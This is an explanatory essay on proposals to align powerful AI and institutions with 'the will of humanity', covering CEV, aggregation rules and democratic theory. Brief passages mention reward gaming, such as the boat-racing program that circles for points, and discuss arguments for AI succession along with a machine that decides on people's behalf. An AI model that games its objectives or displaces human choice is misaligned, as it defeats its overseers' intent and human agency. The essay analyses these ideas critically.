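# Aligning powerful AI and large institutions with the will of humanity

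## What the claim says and where it comes from

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Early work mostly dealt with one person instructing one machine. But a powerful system affects many people who never instruct it and who want different things, and researchers have since begun to ask how a machine could serve a whole population. Governments and large companies have always faced the same difficulty.

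Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, treat aligning AI and aligning institutions as one problem. They claim that for humanity to keep and widen its power to choose its future, the most powerful systems it builds must be those that steer the future toward humanity's will. Those systems are now governments, firms and international bodies, and AI may be next, so the claim applies to existing institutions as well as future AI.

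### The terms of the claim

Power here means effect on the future. Konya and colleagues use energy as a rough measure of it, since changing the physical world takes energy. A human body runs on about 4 gigajoules a year. Civilisation uses nearly twenty times that per person, and its total consumption has grown about 20,000-fold in ten thousand years, with control of it concentrated in organisations. They concede that energy does not capture every kind of influence. A court ruling, for example, can remake a country but takes very little energy to issue. The claim includes AI because companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most human jobs at or above human level. Some people expect such a system to improve itself rapidly into a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person.

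Steering the future means acting in ways that make some futures more likely than others. A system's alignment target is the range of futures it is built to bring about. An alignment system is any system, human or machine, that senses people's will and picks the actions expected to serve that will best. A parliament that holds elections, commissions studies of a bill's likely effects and then votes on it has the parts of an alignment system, even if they work badly. The system doesn't need to have a mind. Korinek and Balwit (2022), who apply welfare economics to AI in *Aligned with Whom*, call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal. By that test, a business, a university and a robot are agents, but a rock almost never is.

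Konya and colleagues define the will of humanity as the set of every living person's considered preferences about the future that are strong enough to move them to act. They build on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that a person's will is the last appetite or aversion before the act. Their definition excludes preferences that people reveal by swiping mindlessly through a social media feed. Humanity's will is a collection of billions of individual wills, many of which conflict and some of which rest on false beliefs. Konya and colleagues prefer "will" to "deliberate preferences" because technology can enlarge people's will by lowering the effort of acting on a preference, because the word is closer to agency, and because they find it more inspiring.

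Humanity is supposed to keep and widen its collective agency, the ability of people together to choose their future and bring it about. This is more than getting what they would like, which a benevolent ruler might also provide. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses "collective agency" differently, to name a quality of a model's answers. A rubric scores this quality from 0 to 5 by how well the answers advance knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality together.

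### Direct and social alignment

Aligning AI with "our" goals raises the question of who "we" are. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

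Their example of the gap is a man called Mark, who builds a recommendation algorithm to keep people engaged on a social network. The algorithm works, but it also makes users far more polarised politically. Mark finds this out and changes nothing. The algorithm has done exactly what he wanted, and the harm falls on everyone else. Economists call such harm an externality, an effect on people who did not agree to it and are not compensated for it. In a second version, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. The software and the harm are the same, but now direct alignment has failed as well, because Mark gave the algorithm too narrow a version of what he wanted.

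The remedies differ accordingly. Direct alignment can fail because operators do not know their own goals or convey them badly, or because the machine carries them out wrongly. Another of Korinek and Balwit's characters leaves race out of the data for a hiring program to avoid bias, and the program learns to use names and addresses instead. Better engineering could help him, but it could do nothing about the Mark who does not care. For such cases, Korinek and Balwit turn to social norms, laws, taxes and rules that bind AI systems directly.

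Social alignment also depends on which society is meant. Korinek and Balwit distinguish groups, countries and the world, and expect less agreement in larger societies. A company's AI that wins customers from a rival serves the company and harms the rival, but a country that approves of competition would not object. Worldwide, they find near-universal agreement on only a few matters, such as avoiding human extinction. They therefore ask AI systems to respect the choices on which society broadly agrees, and leave the rest to individual freedom or politics. Konya and colleagues aim more broadly, to align any system that affects everyone with the whole of humanity's will, including the parts where people want opposite things.

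Chatbot training is a small working example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people judge an AI model's alternative outputs, and a second model learns from their judgments to predict which outputs people prefer. Further training then pushes the first model toward outputs that the second one scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Konya and colleagues count this as a limited alignment system because the people giving feedback judge the answers, not their effects. The technique also leaves open whose feedback to collect, so a company could use it to please its customers, or itself, and ignore everyone else.

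### From peace talks to superintelligence

The argument came from people who build tools for public consultation. Andrew Konya, its lead author, is a physicist by training and co-founded Remesh, a company whose software lets a large group of people answer an open question in their own words and vote on a sample of one another's answers. A model estimates the votes they had no time to cast. Remesh (2021) traces the idea to November 2012, during a week of Israeli airstrikes and Hamas rocket fire. Konya was then a doctoral student with friends on both sides, and one of them jokingly challenged him to write software that could represent the will of the people. In Kent State University's *Alumnus Who Aimed to Solve Major Problem Raises $25 Million*, he says he took this up because ordinary citizens in the conflict had no clear voice at the negotiating table.

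Remesh needed money and turned to market research. The United Nations later adopted its software for peacemaking and had used it more than fifty times by the end of 2023, in Libya, Yemen, Iraq and elsewhere. Konya later returned to the conflict that had first prompted his work, with *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

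His co-authors worked in related areas. Deger Turan was at the AI Objectives Institute, Aviv Ovadya at the AI & Democracy Foundation, Flynn Devine at the Collective Intelligence Project, Lisa Schirch at the University of Notre Dame and Isabella Roberts at Northeastern University London. Lina Qui was a colleague at Remesh, and Daanish Masood listed no affiliation. The paper grew out of a discussion forum that met about every two weeks for seven months from March 2023. Attendees included Colin Megill, co-founder of the consultation tool Polis; the philosopher Iason Gabriel; and Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee, who both contributed to OpenAI's work on public input. Attendees did not necessarily endorse everything in the paper.

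Ceasefires and superintelligence are very different subjects, but they raise a similar problem. A mediator or a minister has to act for many people who disagree, which economists call a problem of one agent with many principals. If a future AI is to act for everyone, its builders will face the same problem, and people who have spent a decade on it may know something useful. Konya, Qiu and Ovadya were working on the AI version by 2022, when they and Michael Varga presented a workshop paper on "multi-principal-agent alignment".

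Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked Megill for help at a meeting in early May 2023, according to Perrigo's *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*. Later that month OpenAI (2023), in *Democratic inputs to AI*, offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide how AI systems should behave, as a step toward democratic oversight of AGI "and, ultimately, superintelligence". OpenAI named Polis and collective response systems, which include Remesh, among its inspirations, and said the results would not bind the company for the time being. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*. Within months Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, had tried out a public process for writing an AI assistant's guidelines. Their code is in OpenAI's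 repository for the programme.

Because of this history, the argument draws on practical experience that most writing on superintelligence lacks. The lead author also has a commercial interest, since Remesh sells one of the tools the paper recommends.

### What Konya and colleagues propose and what they leave open

Konya and colleagues draw a programme from the central claim. They argue that people can sense the will of humanity, at least in part, and use it to guide decisions. Institutions already do this on a small scale with deliberative technology, meaning tools and processes, from juries to online platforms, that help groups weigh options and reasons before deciding. AI can improve these tools, which can in turn guide AI. Konya and colleagues conjecture that the two could improve together, so that AI would automatically become better guided as it became more capable, but they knew of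 no system with that property. They end with three "mandates": produce a trustworthy public record of humanity's will, build deliberative tools into powerful institutions, and ensure that the most powerful AI systems follow the same will.

They estimate that this would cost $10 billion to $100 billion a year. The larger figure comes from applying a commercial ratio, one dollar of market research for every fifty spent on carrying out a decision, to an estimate of how much more of the world's energy use could come to match human will. That estimate is based on assumed percentages, so the cost figures are best read as a sign of ambition.

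The largest gap, which Konya and colleagues point out themselves, is that they take no position on which aggregation rule is right. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or decision, and somebody has to choose one because individual wills conflict. Suppose six villagers mildly favour a dam and the other four would lose their homes to it. A majority vote would approve the dam, but a rule that weighs how strongly people feel probably would not. A government could follow either rule and say that it served the village. Until someone chooses a rule, the claim is incompatible with ignoring people's will but often leaves unclear what following it would require.

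They also favour aligning local systems with local wills. The full will of humanity is a suitable target for something that affects all humans, such as the United Nations or a superintelligence (which they do not advocate building), while a town council should answer to the people its decisions affect. This is sensible but harder to apply than it sounds, since a national energy policy has legal force in only one country but affects the climate everywhere.

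Other reservations concern the language. Konya and colleagues describe their definition of will as a working approximation and their proposals as sketches or hypotheses. Ovadya went further in an attached statement of his own. He agrees that growing AI power needs to be tied to collective decision-making, but fears that "the will of humanity" suggests humanity has one coherent set of goals, and that talk of a "signal" might lead people to think a poll is enough, without the context that real deliberation provides. He also thinks that talk of "winning the AI race" may do harm. This objection applies to the paper's substance as well as its wording, because one of its suggestions is to win the race with a well-aligned system before anyone else does.

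### Moral, conceptual and empirical parts

The claim rests on moral judgments that no experiment can establish, namely that humanity should go on choosing its own future, that every living person should count equally, and that people not yet born should be left out. Someone who thinks humans should eventually hand over control to wiser machines will reject the argument at its first step, and Konya and colleagues tell such readers that the paper is probably not for them. Surveys can measure how many people share these judgments, which affects whether a policy would be accepted but does not make the judgments correct.

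The word "must" in the claim rests largely on definitions. If humanity's will is whatever people would pursue given the power to do so, then a system with a different target will push toward a future people would not have picked wherever the two targets diverge. Data can do little to confirm or refute this step, but philosophers can challenge it, for instance by asking whether people who receive the future they would have chosen have thereby chosen it. We would need a mathematical proof to establish whether any aggregation rule can meet a given list of reasonable conditions.

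Much of the rest is empirical and could be false even if the moral judgment is right. It may be impossible to measure with any accuracy what billions of people want. Governments and firms may already follow the public's wishes more closely than Konya and colleagues suppose, or they may resist every tool that would make them follow those wishes more closely. A method that finds common ground among a thousand volunteers may fail among a billion people who have something to lose, and those who lose may reject its results.

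## The argument from human agency

Konya and colleagues defend their central claim with a short argument in five steps:

1. Humanity should keep and expand its agency. It should be able to choose the future it wants, within the limits of physics.
2. Choosing a system's alignment target means choosing the future that the system will try to bring about.
3. Choosing one target for all powerful systems, or for a single all-powerful one, therefore means choosing what will probably become humanity's future.
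4. Since humanity should choose its own future, humanity must choose that target.
5. Humanity's will is the range of futures that humanity would pursue if it had the power. Making its will the target therefore lets humanity choose, and any target that departs from its will risks suppressing its agency.

*Aligning powerful AI and large institutions with the will of humanity* concludes that the will of humanity is "potentially" the only universal target that necessarily preserves and expands humanity's agency. The hedge is warranted because several steps in the argument are weaker than they look.

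### Weak points in the steps

Keeping human agency and expanding it are separate demands. Someone might want humanity to keep the power it now has over its future but doubt that it should gain more, for instance over the genes of its descendants. The demand to keep agency is easier to accept, and it is enough to rule out handing the future to a dictator. Neither demand settles what should happen when human choice conflicts with something else of value, such as the welfare of animals.

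A chosen target shapes the future only if builders can give it to the system. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the hypothetical example of programmers who train an AI to make people smile and get a machine that fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a milder case that really happened. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

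Gabriel also doubts that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then load whatever values they like. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This method suits moral theories based on maximising something, such as total happiness, better than theories based on rights. If so, choosing the method already narrows the range of values engineers can give the program.

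Rights also make it hard to define a target. It may be wrong to punish an innocent person to prevent a riot, even if everyone else prefers the future without the riot. A defender of the definition can reply that the unjust punishment is part of that future and makes it worse. But a system that only tried to minimise unjust punishments might still punish one innocent person to prevent two others from being unjustly punished, and people who believe in rights object to that.

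Before an AI or institution can follow humanity's will, somebody has to define that will, decide how to measure it and choose an aggregation rule. As Yudkowsky wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." A small group would make that decision on everyone's behalf. Humanity could approve or replace the procedure afterwards, but only if the group had left it open to change. Anyone who accepts the opening premise therefore has a reason to build systems that let people change the procedure as well as the results.

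### Letting better minds take over

Some people reject the opening premise. The best known is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and wants people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) lists four tenets behind his view: the world has no consensus, researchers will eventually create true intelligence, that intelligence will surpass ours, and the most intelligent agents naturally gain power.

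These are predictions, and predicting an outcome does not show that it is good. Advice for or against succession is pointless if nobody can prevent it, but if people can still affect whether it happens, or which successors they get, they need a reason to want it. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton has called the outcome an "unalloyed good", but calling it good does not explain why people should want it.

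He also argues, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. This argument has more force against Konya and colleagues, who count only living humans. If some future AI systems have interests of their own, making them serve the human will might wrong them. One way to avoid this is not to create such systems. Conklin (2023) argues that we have a duty not to create AI beings whose interests exceed ours in quality or quantity, because they would endanger both their own survival and humanity's.

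*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) gives a more careful argument for succession. Shiller assumes that engineers will one day be able to build minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, but without our ageing, cruelty and bias. He then argues that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who those future beings are.

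To support this principle, Shiller compares it with one that most people accept, that we should not enrich ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Our choices about pollution, for example, affect which people are later born, so those who suffer from it might never have existed without it. Polluting must therefore be wrong because we choose a worse future over a better one, not because we make those particular people worse off. Shiller sees no clear line between choosing a worse future and failing to choose a much better one when we could. He concludes that if artificial beings could live far better lives on the same land, energy and materials, humanity should make way for them.

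He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would dwindle over generations, and anyone who wanted children could perhaps still claim a right to have them. His proposal is therefore compatible with letting humanity choose, since he is recommending a choice. Daniel Faggella, an AI-industry analyst, likewise uses "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in humanity's place. That test also leaves the judgment to people, at least the first time.

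But voluntary succession does reveal a gap in the argument of Konya and colleagues. Suppose that after long thought nearly everyone came to agree with Shiller. A system aligned with humanity's will would then help the species die out gradually, which would end humanity's agency. Since following humanity's will may not preserve its agency, a defender of the argument has to say which matters more. If the will matters more, humanity may give up its power to choose, just as a parliament may vote to dissolve its country. Putting agency first would rule out that choice, so the target would no longer be simply humanity's will.

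There are also good reasons not to make that choice. Shiller admits that it is debatable whether artificial creatures would experience things as we do. If they turned out to feel nothing, no one would remain to correct the mistake. People alive today may also lose more than he acknowledges, because many care about families, languages and religions that they expect to outlive them.

How bad the loss would be depends on what makes extinction bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts the answers into three groups. On "equivalence" views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, so a painless, voluntary decline would be acceptable. On "further-loss" views, extinction is also bad because it destroys what humanity would have gone on to enjoy or achieve, though an artificial civilisation might carry some of that on. "Pro-extinctionists"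 think it would be better if humanity no longer existed. A violent takeover by machines would be terrible on either of the first two views, so people can oppose one without agreeing on the value of human survival.

### Getting what you want without deciding

Someone can accept the opening premise and still doubt that following people's will protects their agency. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has a machine, the Provider, that perfectly predicts what the residents would want after careful thought and supplies it. The Provider works out that 6,100 residents would vote for a bridge at the old ferry landing after a full debate, and it builds the bridge overnight. It chooses the school curriculum and hires the doctor in the same way, and it settles quarrels over fences before the neighbours notice them. The town always gets what its own votes would have produced. But in twenty years the council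 has never met, and nobody has had to weigh a budget or persuade a neighbour.

The town's outcomes are perfectly aligned with its residents' will, but the residents decided none of them. They still have some influence, because the Provider would dig a tunnel if they came to prefer one. But they no longer form their views by arguing with each other, and they cannot take responsibility for choices they did not make. Their ability to switch the Provider off also depends on its forecast of whether they would want to.

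The Provider is a harder case than the usual warnings about machines that take over for our own good, because it doesn't override what people want. The robots in *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story Yudkowsky mentions, protect people from harm and distress but care nothing for their liberty. They clearly fail to follow the human will, because they override what people want.

Konya and colleagues' definition of will offers a partial reply. Under it, a system can sense people's will only through deliberate, voluntary actions, such as votes, whose effect on the future everyone involved understands. A machine that read people's minds while they slept would not be sensing their will. Residents who never had to consider anything would also stop forming considered preferences, so the Provider would gradually destroy the preferences it was supposed to satisfy. However, people don't have time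 to act on every question, and the same definition lets a system extrapolate from the answers it has to the ones it lacks, which makes it more like the Provider as its extrapolation improves.

Another reply is that people want to decide things for themselves, so a machine that left them nothing to decide would not be giving them what they want. Even Shiller grants that if we could always get whatever we wanted, our lives might be happy but meaningless. This reply works if the people of a town care about self-government, but not if they are busy and would gladly hand over decisions about the fences, then the curriculum and then the budget. They could lose their influence without ever choosing to give it up.

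The argument from agency therefore supports more than following people's will. The people affected have to make some of the decisions themselves and be able to refuse a result or replace the system. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) similarly favours AI that helps people deliberate "without substituting machine judgment for human choice". *To make sure AI advances democracy, first ask who does it serve*, in Tech Policy Press, bases a similar position on the claim that democracy's legitimacy comes from how people decide, whatever they decide.

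This requirement can lead to worse outcomes, because residents who choose the site of the bridge themselves may choose badly where the Provider would not. Anyone who values agency has to accept some of these outcomes, and Konya and colleagues do not say how many.

### One target or many

Giving all systems a universal target is very different from giving one to a single all-powerful system, though Konya and colleagues write as if the two cases were alike. The target of a machine that controls everything largely determines the future. When thousands of governments, firms and AI systems act at once, the future results from their combined actions, and no one has chosen it.

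Aligning each system with the people it serves does not guarantee a future that those people would choose. Two governments may each arm against the other because their citizens want security, until both countries are less safe. People may also get a future they would choose from systems with quite different aims, just as a farmer, a miller and a baker who work only for themselves can feed a town that none of them set out to feed.

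Sutton wants people and AI to pursue many aims through "decentralized cooperation" rather than share a common purpose, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government, and he thinks both can flourish that way. He draws a parallel with human politics, where he would also avoid centralised control based on fear. His approach can appeal even to people who reject his views on succession. When many systems pursue many aims, a mistake in one of them does limited damage and others can learn from it. People who dislike one system can turn to another, and control of any one system is not worth a war. Trade already lets people pursue very different goals without agreeing on any of them, although it gives the rich more say than the poor. A similar proposal for AI in Tech Policy Press would give people personal AIs that take part in larger systems of many agents.

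But some dangers spread beyond the group that creates them. One group's engineered virus would threaten everybody, whatever the other groups had chosen. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Reinventing democracies infrastructures can cut the likelihood of dystopia* describes two bad paths. In autocratic centralisation, powerful companies and authoritarian countries alone control extraordinarily powerful AI. In ungovernable decentralisation, everyone has unrestricted access to it, and somebody causes massive and irreversible harm, deliberately or by accident. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* recommends combining democratic forms of both centralisation and decentralisation, and investing in the democratic institutions this would require.

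A narrower version of the original claim can accommodate this. Konya and colleagues allow that a global system might consist of many local ones. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Konya co-authored, argues that democratic control of AI is particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. In this narrower version, humanity would jointly decide matters that unavoidably affect more than one group, and set the rules under which different systems interact. Within those rules, systems could serve all sorts of aims, including ones that most people find pointless. The argument for a single universal target succeeds only where one system or one decision settles the future for everyone.

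### Rival targets

The argument also depends on the claim that no other target would do as well. The simplest alternative is to align AI with the operator's instructions, or with what the operator meant by them. Gabriel prefers intentions because following instructions literally can produce results the operator never wanted, as when everything King Midas touched turned to gold. But an operator can intend to hurt people, and this direct alignment does not protect anyone else. Its advantage is that an actual person makes the decision, can see the results, and can take the blame or change course. The other targets all require someone to estimate or construct what many people want. An AI system that follows instructions preserves its operator's agency very well, but it preserves humanity's agency only if humanity has some control over the operator.

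In Yudkowsky's starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his instruction but doesn't help him, because he chose it only by guessing wrong. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea to humankind. It is what humankind would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, had matured further together and were "more the people we wished we were", insofar as these wishes agree. Almost everyone would still want to avoid extinction, so a system following CEV would try to prevent it. People would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, an example in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, and the system should leave those alone.

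Yudkowsky wanted to correct moral errors as well as factual ones. Many people alive today remember when black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and our descendants may find some of our customs just as shameful. Programmers who built present-day morality into a powerful machine would also build in its mistakes, and probably add a few of their own. He therefore meant CEV to be a starting procedure that humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or abolish. He also wanted programmers to have no more say than anyone else, and he wanted to avoid giving rival groups a motive to fight over the machine.

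The great strength of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is that it allows for error, including error by the people who build the system. Konya and colleagues treat volition as basically the same as will, but their definition of will includes the parts that rest on false beliefs. A person who opposes a tax law only because she wrongly thinks it will raise her taxes has a will against that law. CEV would instead count what she would want if she understood the law.

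The weakness of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is that a machine's forecast of what wiser versions of us would say could outweigh the objections of actual people. Yudkowsky held that humanity's volition itself makes the decisions about the AI's code, rather than being something outside the AI that the AI tries to satisfy. He expected direct voting to take over as people grew wiser, but until then the forecast would determine the decisions. Yudkowsky would not accept this from a human being. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, no politician should claim to be following Fred's volition. CEV is therefore a target for a superintelligence but a dangerous one for a government, although the argument from agency is supposed to apply to both.

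Better information also doesn't guarantee better aims. Arbital describes a possible world in which 90 percent of people would happily own artificial beings as slaves, however much they knew. The suggested safeguard is a vote, based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, that could reject the result but not edit it. After a rejection, a second attempt would leave out any part of a person's extrapolated thinking that would disregard everyone else if it had the power. This might prevent such a horror, but it also gives a small group a veto over the rest of humanity.

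Gabriel starts from the possibility that people have bad aims. People often want to control other people's private lives, and some want to see others suffer. Those who have grown up with very little may have learned to ask for very little. A system that faithfully followed the will of humanity would carry out the bad aims and preserve the low expectations. Gabriel also rejects having a machine follow whatever moral theory its builders believe to be true. Reasonable people would go on disagreeing with the theory even if it were correct, so the machine would be imposing it on them.

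Gabriel looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can each accept for their own reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Human rights are the main example, since some people defend them because they believe life is sacred and others because rights reduce suffering. Gabriel also borrows Rawls's method of asking what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society. He thinks they would want AI to be safe and would probably want humans to have chances to control it. They might also insist that it benefit the world's poorest people first. Democratic approval would then make the principles binding, which a good argument alone cannot do.

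Gabriel's approach sets limits on what a majority may do to other people, which neither the will of humanity nor CEV is certain to do. It can also protect animals and people not yet born. However, principles broad enough for everyone to accept tend to give a system little guidance about what to do. This is true of rights against violence, which have wide support. Rights to food or health care offer more guidance but have less support. Gabriel cites a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found widespread agreement on words such as "fairness" and "transparency" but not on what they meant. Few of the documents came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America.

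Fair principles and CEV both depend on finding agreement. Tyler John's "deep democracy" is meant to give everyone a share of the future even where they disagree. His *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (August 2025) proposes aligning AGI with a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", meaning everything the person values and how much. He contrasts this with today's elections, in which 51 percent of voters can get their way. One mechanism he has in mind is quadratic voting, where one vote on an issue takes one credit, two take four and three take nine, so people use the most credits on what they care about most.

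John addresses readers who would ideally like an AGI to share their own values. He gives them three reasons to settle for deep democracy: people more powerful than they are may build the AGI, imposing one's values on everyone is wrong, and if everyone tried it, the resulting race would destroy much of what they were fighting over. He also appeals to moral uncertainty, since a few things may be enormously more valuable than all the rest and nobody knows which. A future with room for everyone's values has a good chance of including some of them, while one built on a single moral theory could miss them all.

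The merit of John's proposal is that it preserves unusual values, so a person who cares intensely about something that bores everyone else still gets some of it. But a process that is sensitive to everything people value is also sensitive to malice. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky, crediting Thomas Cederborg, describes how badly this could go. Suppose that groups bargain over the future, and that if talks fail, a lottery makes one random person dictator. Suppose also that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. For the other 99 percent, the lottery is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than having no future at all. They would concede almost anything to avoid it, so the 1 percent could take nearly everything. A different fallback would remove this threat, but somebody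 would have to choose it, and that choice can affect the outcome more than anyone's vote.

These targets can be combined. Gabriel points to moral rules that leave people free to direct their own affairs unless they would harm someone else, and an AI system could have a similar structure. A city's traffic AI might take orders from its operators, under rules that the residents made and can change, and subject to rights that no majority can vote away. The residents' will would govern the rules but would be only part of the system's target. That is less than Konya and colleagues ask for, but unlike people in the Provider's town, the residents would have to meet and decide what the rules should be.

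## Whether humanity has a will, and who counts

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether a group as large as humanity can have a will. Humanity has never met or voted as a whole, as a town's residents can.

### From one person's will to everyone's

Konya and colleagues borrow their definition of will, the last appetite or aversion before the act, from "Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions", a chapter of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes describes deliberation as a succession of appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about a possible action, which ends when the person acts or comes to think the action impossible. By this definition, someone who thinks for months about leaving a job and then stays had an inclination to leave, but not the will to. Hobbes rejected earlier philosophers' definition of the will as a "rational appetite" because it would mean that nobody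 could voluntarily act against reason.

For Hobbes, then, a will exists only when somebody acts or decides not to. Konya and colleagues extend the term to everything a person would decide, in any situation, about any possible future. A government or an AI system can consult this kind of will before acting, but much of it concerns choices that nobody has faced. A nurse in Lagos may have no view about how quickly people should settle Mars. If she formed one during a weekend of discussion, it might depend on which speaker she heard first.

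Hobbes also denied that a crowd has a single will of its own. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*, he argues that a multitude becomes one person only when one man or one assembly represents it with every member's consent, and that the unity belongs to the representative. If he is right, humanity could have a single will only after appointing a representative, so there would be no earlier will to check the representative's decisions against.

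Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought a people could have a common will. In *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he distinguishes the general will, which considers only the common interest, from the will of all, which is "no more than a sum of particular wills". Suppose every merchant in a port wants to be excused from the harbour tax, though they all need the harbour. The will of all includes each merchant's wish to be excused, while the general will is that they all pay. Rousseau expected private wishes to cancel out if citizens were well informed, formed no factions and did not communicate with each other before voting. The last condition would rule out the group discussion that Konya and colleagues recommend.

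Their own definition is much closer to the will of all. It includes private wishes, such as one woman's wish to be free of back pain, and wishes that contradict each other. They considered counting only wishes that are coherent, or that people reach by deliberating together, but thought it "ethically dubious" to begin by excluding part of anyone's will. They represent the result as a will matrix, a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future. Each entry records how much that person wants the statement to come true. The matrix doesn't combine the rows, so it doesn't show what humanity as a whole wants.

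### Riker's case against a popular will

The American political scientist William Riker argued that any such verdict comes partly from the voting procedure. In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), he criticized a view he called populism. The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* describes this view as two beliefs, that government policy ought to follow the will of the people and that people are free when their wishes are law.

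Riker argued that different voting systems can produce different results from the same preferences, as Mackie explains in *Is Democracy Impossible?*, so a result reflects the system as well as the voters. He also thought that politicians often manipulate votes, for instance by controlling which options people vote on, and that nobody can tell the manipulated results from the honest ones. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he concluded that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". He still supported elections. The Cato Institute compares his position with that of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who valued democracy because it lets people replace a government peacefully.

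Riker's best-known example is the American presidential election of 1860. He estimated how voters would have ranked the four candidates and found a cycle, in which majorities prefer one candidate to a second and the second to a third, but the third to the first. He claimed that Abraham Lincoln, Stephen Douglas or John Bell could each have won under some voting rule. The political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined the election and disagreed. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *1860 and electoral systems* (2008), he showed that Douglas would have won whether officials had compared the candidates in pairs, given points for each place in a voter's ranking, or let voters approve as many candidates as they liked.

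*Democracy Defended* (Mackie 2003) examines every serious reported case of a cycle and argues that cycles and manipulation are not harmful, frequent or incurable enough to undermine democracy. This is a good answer to the charge that voting is meaningless, since several sensible methods could hardly keep producing the same result if voters' preferences didn't favor any result. But the choice of rule still mattered in 1860, when Lincoln might have lost under a different one. Mackie's evidence also comes from elections and legislatures that consider a few options at a time. The will matrix can have any number of columns, and theorems about combining preferences give reason to expect more trouble there.

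Ingham (2013) instead replies that the problems Riker raised for Rousseau's model of direct democracy support a republican theory of democracy, not Riker's own liberalism. Republicans in this sense want citizens to share control of their government equally, so that no one is at another person's mercy. Citizens can share control equally even if they had no common will before they voted.

### A compass for decisions

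Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, apply this dispute to the digital tools that Konya and colleagues favour, and discuss the will matrix by name. They hold that a collective will is indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about what a people wants apart from some procedure for finding out.

They give three reasons. One is Riker's point about voting rules, which they illustrate with seven voters and three candidates:

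| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

If the candidate with the most first choices wins, *a* wins with four. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, *b* wins by nine points to eight. Another argument is that people's preferences depend on how and where someone asks them. A secret ballot protects voters from coercion and a public one makes them answerable for their votes, so the same people may vote differently, and neither result obviously shows their real preferences. Lastly, theorists have never agreed on what a general will is.

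Tools for finding common ground involve similar choices. Revel and Pénigaud describe a method Remesh has used that favours statements with support across groups. Suppose that 80 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans approve of another. The method prefers the second statement because its lowest support in either party is higher. If the parties are equally large, though, the first has more total support, at 45 percent compared with 32.5 percent, so someone had to decide that agreement across parties matters more.

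Revel and Pénigaud argue that such tools can offer "reasonable representations" of the collective will. A reasonable representation changes when people's preferences really change, so it is not arbitrary. It interprets what people want, as an elected parliament does, and it can be wrong. They compare it to a compass, which helps travellers choose a direction but does not prescribe a route.

They therefore oppose making the output of these tools binding. Anyone who could claim to embody exactly what the people want could silence opponents in the name of a will that the opponents supposedly share. Citizens stay free to object only while everyone accepts that the people may want something other than what their representatives say. Opaque AI increases this danger because voters can understand how officials count ballots but cannot check whether a language model treated every contribution equally.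 The model also cannot take responsibility for its answer. If people believed the model was superintelligent as well, few would feel qualified to disagree with it.

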